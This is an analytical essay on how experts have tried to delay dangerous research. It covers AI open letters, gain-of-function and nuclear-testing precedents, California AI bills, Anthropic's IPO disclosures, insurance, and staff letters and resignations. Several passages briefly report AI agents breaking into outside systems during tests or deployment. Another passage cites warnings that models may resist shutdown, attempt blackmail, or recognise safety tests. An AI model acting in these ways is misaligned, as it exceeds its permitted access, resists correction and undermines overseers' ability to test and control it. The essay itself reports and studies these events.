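On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter.

Hundreds of people signed, including more than 100 professors of AI. Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had not signed the March letter but signed this one. Bill Gates, who had publicly argued against the March request, also signed.

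The chief executives could sign the statement because it didn't commit them to any action, and no change to a training run followed. But their signatures made it harder for the companies to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry, since outsiders could now quote the companies' own leaders.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". About a week later he announced the first international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests some influence, but Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to discuss AI risks before the statement came out.

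### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a third statement. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably.

More than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By August 2026 the total had reached 134,015. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

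| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met |
| Signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | No | Yes | No |
| What a developer would have to stop | A defined type of run | Nothing | Work towards superintelligence, with no set starting point |
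| Training runs known to have changed | None | None | None |

Nobody is responsible for deciding when the 2025 statement's conditions are met, a weakness it shares with the 2015 declaration on gene-edited babies. A developer can also say that its next model won't be superintelligent, and nobody can prove otherwise before training. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for holding back training that year concerned their own models and safeguards.

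### Objections and replies

Many critics thought the March letter exaggerated what AI could do. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it a misleading letter about "sci-fi" dangers. The institute replied that no natural law prevents AI from matching people at almost any task, that the companies were openly trying to achieve this, and that success would have profound consequences. The critics' view was better supported for GPT-4 than for its successors. It has been much harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction since AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

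Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the first paper that the letter cites, said that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. The institute answered that it cared about both, and Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that many signers did too. In an experiment published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed about 10,800 people different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the experiment measured worry, and attention in newspapers and parliaments may be scarcer.

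A warning can also be good publicity. An executive who says that his product might end humanity is also telling investors that it is powerful, and he may welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. This objection is strongest against the May 2023 statement, because the chief executives gave up nothing by signing it. It is weaker against the other two, which called for their companies to give something up. Marcus, who warned the senators about rules that keep out "the little players", also told them that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent in person, though a sincere warning can still help to sell the product.

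The most damaging objection to the March letter was that nobody could enforce or verify a pause. The signers asked for verification without explaining how it would work. In its FAQs, the institute suggested limiting the computing power used in a training run, and Tegmark later argued that governments could monitor the few firms that make the chips and the huge data centres that use them. Altman told the senators that computing power would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, though he preferred to decide by what a model can do. He and the signers therefore agreed more on how to measure a model than on whether to pause.

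The institute also had to explain why other countries wouldn't catch up during the pause, and it said six months was too short for that. But the work the pause was supposed to allow would have taken longer than six months, and a pause long enough to finish it would have given rivals more time to catch up.

In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the superintelligence statement lacked detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. This is plausible, and the 2026 bills are consistent with it, but it means the statement depends on other people to do that work.

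### Effects on governments and public opinion

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists what had happened since March: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls showing public concern. A year after the letter, Aguirre added President Biden's executive order on AI and the British summit to the list.

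The March letter probably deserves only part of the credit. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. The letter's influence is clearer in two cases. The institute reports that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to urge governments to act faster on the agency's AI ethics principles. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley asked all three witnesses whether they supported the pause.

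Hawley described the letter as a request to stop "any further AI development", and Marcus corrected him. The letter was short and public, yet Hawley's description left out its most important limit. After Montgomery questioned whether a pause was practical, Hawley turned to another idea, letting people sue AI companies for harm. In September, Marcus said there had been a lot of talk but "not enough action".

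The evidence on public opinion is weaker than it looks. Tegmark cited a poll in which two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but a poll taken after a letter can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind. Results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and 69% supported one. That same month, the research group Rethink Priorities presented both sides in its question, and about half supported a pause.

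A poll released with the 2025 statement found that about two thirds of American adults opposed creating superintelligence, at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. A similar share had wanted a pause two years earlier. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the letters may have revealed a caution that most people already felt.

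## Persuading funders, legislators and investors

An expert who can't persuade a developer can try someone the developer depends on. A funder can stop paying for a project, a legislature can forbid it or make it more expensive, and investors and insurers can charge more for a risk they have learned about. The expert then has to convince people who usually know less about the science than the developer does, and who may use their power over the developer to do something the expert never asked for.

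### The pause in gain-of-function funding

The disputed kind of gain-of-function research gives a dangerous virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. When the bird flu researchers ended their voluntary pause in 2013, their critics turned to the US government, which paid for much of the work.

In June 2014 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax. In early July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Days later the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1.

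The Cambridge Working Group (2014), made up of 18 scientists and other experts, opened its 14 July statement with these accidents. It said that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. Many of these were minor lapses, and few led to an infection. RT Magazine's *scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens* reported that the group wanted scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic strains until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, whose signers included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that existing safety rules were adequate.

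On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when a new policy required a government panel to weigh the risks and benefits of such projects before they received money. By early 2019 the panel had approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

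A stricter policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump replaced it the day before. His executive order cut off funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with weak oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials wrote new rules. He gave them 120 days to write the rules, but they missed the deadline.

The White House cited the summer's accidents when it announced the 2014 pause, but they don't explain why it paused gain-of-function research, since none of the three involved such an experiment. The accidents alone were a reason to improve vial inventories and anthrax inactivation, and the agencies did tighten such procedures. Scientists critical of gain-of-function research had argued that the same carelessness would be far worse with an enhanced virus, and the government did roughly what they had asked. These critics had been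 saying similar things since 2011 without getting a funding pause, so the accidents probably determined the timing, though the critics influenced the government's choice of what to pause.

NIH could impose the pause because the researchers needed its money. Frontier AI developers get their funding from customers and investors, so no public agency can halt a training run by withholding money.

### Pauling's petition and the test ban

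The campaign against nuclear testing opposed dangerous experiments that governments were doing themselves. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop the tests. He and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, delivered it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, and the total later passed 11,000.

The campaign rested partly on evidence others could measure. Nuclear explosions in the air scatter strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and ends up in children's bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth, eventually gathering about 320,000. Their first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen as testing increased.

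The teeth proved that people had been exposed to radiation, but not that it had made them ill. Pauling assumed that harm was proportional to dose, even for tiny doses, which implied large numbers of cancers and birth defects across the world's population. Edward Teller, who debated him on television in 1958, thought the doses were too small to matter much. The study couldn't settle their disagreement, but it gave parents a reason to care about an argument that had mostly concerned physicists until then.

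The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When President Kennedy asked Americans to support it, he spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. His appeal is good evidence that the fallout argument helped win support for the treaty, but weaker evidence that it led him to negotiate one.

Several other causes contributed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers, which had just finished large series of tests and hoped to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. The three governments had informally stopped testing in late 1958, ten months after the petition reached the United Nations, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 even though the evidence on fallout had grown stronger.

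The treaty's limits also suggest that countries' willingness to stop testing depended heavily on what they would give up. The superpowers could continue testing underground, and did so for decades. France and China, still developing their weapons, refused to sign and kept testing in the air, although they had access to the same evidence. Verification also mattered. Instruments could detect an atmospheric test from abroad, but an underground one could look like an earthquake, and the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. A secret training run is more like an underground test, because it would be hard to identify from abroad.

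### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, most of them against their employers' position. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

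Opponents argued that the developer of a general-purpose tool can't be responsible for everything people do with it. They worried most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because fear of lawsuits might stop companies from releasing them. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, and only against disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI said that the federal government should make such rules, but Congress had passed none.

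The legislature approved the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, even though small, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He was right that cost is a crude measure of danger, but that is at least as good a reason for a broader law as for no law.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess them, and that companies report incidents. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

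| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety plan, security and a means of shutdown | No specific duty for each run |
| Before release | No release if the risk of a disaster is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits, with fines tied to the cost of training | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

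The scientists and employees persuaded both chambers to pass SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A year later they got SB 53, which left out most of the parts that would have affected a training run. In the inequality for delay, SB 1047 would have raised $s$, the share of the loss that a developer counts as its own. SB 53 mostly requires developers to give outsiders information. A fine of $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, though a company may care more about the embarrassment. These weaker requirements are probably why SB 53 became law and why Anthropic could endorse it outright.

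### Washington's answer to the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, the employees who signed the petition about a slowdown addressed the government instead of their own companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked it to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

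The government was already delaying models for its own reasons. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, according to Nolan, and officials had made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These measures affected release, not training, but they show that the administration would hold back a model it saw as a national security problem.

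The Trump administration was much less receptive to a general slowdown. After a run of resignations and disclosures in September, Trump called the alarm a "hoax", spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that any slowdown would only help China, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with the companies. If the warnings led to the accord, they produced a set of promises but not the slowdown that the experts mainly wanted.

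The midterm elections of November 2026 produced a Congress more willing to regulate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

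This result doesn't show what voters think of expert warnings, because the poll put AI and data centres in one question. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes candidates campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Someone who votes against a data centre because of her electricity bill may never have heard of loss of control. Her vote could still slow training, since a developer without enough data centres can't run its largest models.

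The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's agreement, but he can veto their bills. To override him, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Some Republicans might help, since Crowell & Moring find bipartisan interest in mandatory safety frameworks, kill switches and even a ban on superintelligence. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to keep control of the subject. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects the Democrats to face a difficult fight.

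Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

Amodei wants states to stay free to go further than Congress, but a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, leaked to reporters in October, would have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic official said the company would revise that part, and Amodei's November essay was more favorable to the states. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Developers who ask for regulation also help to write it, and outside experts who want a strong law can't rely on them to propose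 strict provisions.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted 38 pages to them. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or try blackmail. It also admitted in its confidential September draft that models may recognise safety tests, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

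Scientists had already put many of these warnings in open letters, but now they come from the developer, which faces legal consequences for misleading anyone. Even so, they should change an investor's estimate of the danger only slightly. Lawyers list every conceivable risk because a company can be sued for leaving one out, so a frightening paragraph is almost as likely if the danger is small as if it is large. The specific facts are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports.

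Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Its directors must weigh its public-benefit purpose as well as shareholders' interests, which gives them some legal cover for a costly delay. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring sweeping regulation for all of them. A developer therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, which gives some help to anyone proposing a joint agreement.

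Anthropic shareholders who took the warnings seriously could do little by voting. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders control a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside investors can only buy or sell shares, which affects the price at which Anthropic raises money. thezvi also reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, because the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals, so anyone who bought shares on that basis was funding the work that many experts most wanted to slow.

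### Whether markets reward or punish delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next pre-training run. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares opened about 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9% from $91.88, which added about $190 billion to the company's value.

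To find out what the announcement was worth, one would need the abnormal return,

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - \text{return expected without the news}.$$

The actual return is 15.9%, but the last term is hard to estimate because analysts normally use months of past prices, and this stock had traded for only six days. It had already risen 24% from its low on 25 November to its close on the 27th, before the announcement. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), published by a German site, lists other reasons for the jump on the 30th: rumours of strong November sales, reports about a coming announcement on encryption, and the stock's entry into the MSCI indexes that day, which required some funds to buy it.

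The delay wasn't entirely new either. Anthropic had disclosed in October that it was postponing pre-training of a frontier model by more than a month, and Tech Trenches argues that this was the same delay. Investors who had read the prospectus should already have taken it into account. Anthropic did not withdraw any products from sale because of the delay.

So the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. It is somewhat better evidence that they don't punish a short delay severely, since a large drop would have been hard to miss even on such a busy day. Nobody has tested how investors would react if a developer gave up a model for a year while its rivals continued.

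Investors don't seem to have penalized AI companies much for the danger either. During the alarm in September, OpenAI was considering a funding round that would have doubled its valuation to $1.5 trillion, according to the Cyprus Mail report. When Anthropic's shares fell about 10% on their second day, The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributed the wider fall in AI shares mainly to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, but also mentioned fears of political obstacles to data centres. The voters who opposed data centres may therefore have affected investors more than the scientists did.

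### Liability and insurance

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September that laboratories don't need to coordinate a slowdown because they would face "significant liability" if their models caused harm. His argument has some merit for moderate harms. Insurers who specialise in AI think the largest companies may be accumulating liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times.

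The argument fails for the largest harms because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which for Anthropic was about $1.4 trillion at the end of November. If a disaster cost the world $20 trillion, they would bear at most 7% of it, however strict the law. Liability therefore limits $s$ to 0.07 for them. The limit is lower for bigger disasters, and nobody could sue after the worst ones.

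Insurance could help because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer that charges according to risk gives the developer a reason to reduce it, and it may insist on tests or safeguards as a condition of cover. But the available policies are tiny. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If the chance of a full claim were 1% a year, a fair premium would be

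$$0.01 \times \$50\ \text{million} = \$500{,}000.$$

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a premium of this size, or even one ten times as large, wouldn't affect a decision about training.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company had given some uncapped indemnities and faced rising costs for insuring its directors. Meanwhile, insurers are removing AI risks from ordinary business policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. These clauses could reduce demand for the developers' products, but they apply equally to a shop using a chatbot and a company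 training a frontier model.

Directors' insurance might have more influence on individual executives, since it protects their own money. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, suggested that if staff had reported a safety problem under the September accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors. Executives would then have a personal reason to act on internal warnings, but also to stop staff from putting them in writing.

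## Staff letters, refusals and resignations

Researchers at a frontier developer can withhold their work, which the company can't quickly replace. They can refuse a task, leave for a rival, or talk good candidates out of applying. Voters and shareholders lack this leverage. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said there weren't enough AI researchers to go around, and that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

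### What gives staff leverage

In a 2020 analysis, Belfield gave two explanations for the early successes of activism in AI. One treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. Such a network tends to persuade decision-makers when the issue is new and uncertain, and when the experts have access to those decision-makers and are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers largely met these conditions.

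The other explanation is bargaining power, the ability to make disagreement damaging for the other side while withstanding the damage to yourself. A technology company can't stockpile its product before a dispute as a factory can, because the product needs constant maintenance. A company that sells to the public, as Google does, is also more vulnerable to bad publicity than one with a few large clients. Employers were competing hard for AI specialists, who could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little or no industry experience.

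Belfield thought this leverage might fade because universities were training more specialists, newcomers might not share the older researchers' culture, and the terms of the debate would become harder to change. The number of existing specialists was also uncertain, with estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from about 22,000 people to 300,000.

In the inequality for delay, $D$ is what a developer saves by not driving people away. It can be split into three parts:

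$$D = n \times q \times v,$$

where $n$ is the number of employees who object, $q$ is the extra chance that each of them leaves if the company goes ahead, and $v$ is the cost of losing one. If 3,000 people object, each is 2% more likely to leave, and each departure costs $1 million, $D$ is $60 million. (These numbers are invented.) A letter tells managers roughly how large $n$ is, but they have to guess $q$, because signing takes a minute and commits nobody to resign.

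### Star Wars, Project Maven and KAIST

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, which critics called Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the 20 leading physics departments.

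The signers gave up possible grants, but they were asking the government to abandon a programme that cost about $3 billion a year and that Reagan had championed himself, and the government continued it. Most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, and other academics still applied for the rest. Congress, however, repeatedly gave Reagan less than he asked for. The pledge may have helped by showing that many leading physicists thought the plan unworkable, but Congress was also worried about a large budget deficit.

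Google employees asked for much less in 2018. Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google's part in it became public in March. In April about 3,000 employees, roughly 3.5% of the staff of Google's parent company, signed a letter against it, and in June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. According to leaked emails, the work was worth about $15 million, and Google hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was about 0.2% of the parent company's revenue. With the invented numbers above, losing staff would have cost Google more than the contract was worth at the time, but less than it might have become worth.

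Employees probably changed this decision. The timing fits, about a dozen people resigned, and the head of Google's cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Belfield found that other letters that year, from staff at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce over work for US immigration agencies, did not succeed as clearly.

That April, 50 researchers from outside the South Korean university KAIST boycotted it by refusing to collaborate with its employees. KAIST satisfied them by promising not to work on autonomous weapons, though it may not have had to give up anything to keep that promise.

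| | SDI pledge | Project Maven | KAIST boycott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers | About 3,000 Google employees | 50 outside researchers |
| What they withheld | Their own SDI research | Nothing at first; a few later resigned | Collaboration with the university |
| What agreeing would cost | A programme of about $3 billion a year | About $15 million, perhaps $250 million a year later | A public promise, perhaps nothing more |
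| Result | Programme continued | Contract not renewed | KAIST made the promise |

The results correlate more closely with the size of the sacrifice than with the number of participants. With only three cases this could be chance, but the inequality predicts it.

After the Maven protest, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In 2026 it signed a deal with the Pentagon that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that Turner rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. When these failed, he resigned. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says these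 commitments aren't binding.

This is a fair test of Belfield's forecast, because the company and the issue were nearly the same as in 2018. Leverage declined, as he expected, and $n$ was about 12 times smaller. But military contracts had also become more normal for technology companies, and probably more valuable, so the failure doesn't show that Google's researchers had become easier to replace.

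### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* had far more support among AI researchers than Turner's petition did. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace the automated development of AI.

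They didn't say what those tools would be or when anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 (24%) anonymous. That evening, Andrew Trask divided slightly later counts by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces his figures.

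| Employer | Signers in the saved copy | Share of all signers | Share of staff, by Trask's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% (546 of 5,567) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% (350 of 10,473) |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% (199 of 10,219) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not counted |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not counted |

The shares of staff who signed are rough estimates. Trask's headcount for Google seems to cover only DeepMind, although some signers worked in other parts of Google. The headcounts also include recruiters and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures.

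An unusual number of senior people signed, including Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement for lacking detail and now worked at OpenAI, also signed. He said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. Sam Altman and Hassabis weren't among the leaders at the top of the list, and thezvi noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, though a scheme for pacing the whole frontier would need all of them.

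Anthropic endorsed the letter outright and pointed out that it had called for such tools in its own research the month before. OpenAI endorsed the letter more guardedly, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had tried to hold OpenAI to much the same wording.

### Whether the letter put pressure on management

According to Axios, Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, which makes the company an unlikely target of the letter. The signers asked nothing of their employers and nobody threatened to leave, so $n$ was large but $q$ was close to zero. On this evidence, the letter was mainly a joint appeal by staff and management.

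Employer approval also makes a signature less informative. An employee risks little by signing a text that the company has seen and its chief executive has signed. Still, 267 people chose to stay anonymous. Some may have feared their managers and others abuse from strangers, so the figure is only a hint that signing carried some risk.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording had suffered and supposed that the companies' communications teams had fought over it. He compared the opening line, about AI's potential to create a better future, to engineers praising a bridge's effect on commuting times while arguing over whether it would collapse. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed on the substance but thought many fewer people would have signed if the wording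 had included "stop".

The case for a joint appeal is stronger than Soares's criticism suggests. If competition keeps each company from slowing down, employees who persuade their own chief executive still haven't solved the problem. The companies also can't simply agree to slow down together, because that might break competition law. Only a government can remove that obstacle, and it may listen more readily when employees and executives agree.

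Readers of thezvi's post disagreed about whether the letter would work. One argued that staff letters succeed when they pressure management, as the OpenAI letter of November 2023 did, and expected this one to have as little effect on policy as the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said credible public statements make it politically safer for them to act. Neither had evidence about this letter, which was a day old. Nolan later linked the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to the letter, though the break-ins are an obvious alternative explanation.

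The letter may have had a slower effect inside the companies. Before it, a worried researcher at Meta or Google couldn't easily tell how many colleagues felt the same way. Afterwards she knew, and could point to senior people at her own company who had signed. Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the list, resigned six weeks later.

### Resignations from 2024 to 2026

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in the same week of May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but Leike said the team had often struggled to get enough. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days, then created a new safety committee of its board. Leike joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, another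 researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI.

Unlike Leike's complaint, which was specific enough for OpenAI's board to check, Mrinank Sharma's was too general to verify. Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic and left on 9 February 2026. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, written under the name mrinank, he told colleagues that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He had described the problem in more detail in two internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He left to rest, write and perhaps study poetry. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training later in February, and there is no sign that his letter made the company more cautious.

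Other people left that week for different reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and that two of xAI's co-founders also quit. Hitzig objected to what OpenAI did with its product, not to the danger of training it, though news stories often group such departures as one wave of alarm.

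Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and explained why two weeks later. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near-misses, and submit to independent assessment. He thinks even holding AI to its current rate of progress could be a win, and does not ask for an immediate halt. He then joined METR, which does such assessments, giving up his access as an employee for the freedom to judge the companies from outside.

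Coxon's resignation on 8 September had by far the largest audience. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any of his shares, while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. He kept his stake in OpenAI.

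Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence against the suspicion that such warnings are publicity, because he no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. But it doesn't make him better informed. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, though he feared that pressure would force it to. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he says that no single breakthrough made him leave. An executive who already knew how fast the models were improving would have learned very little about the probability of harm from his post.

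Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that two people still at Anthropic supported the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. These admissions are striking, though all three men had seen much the same evidence.

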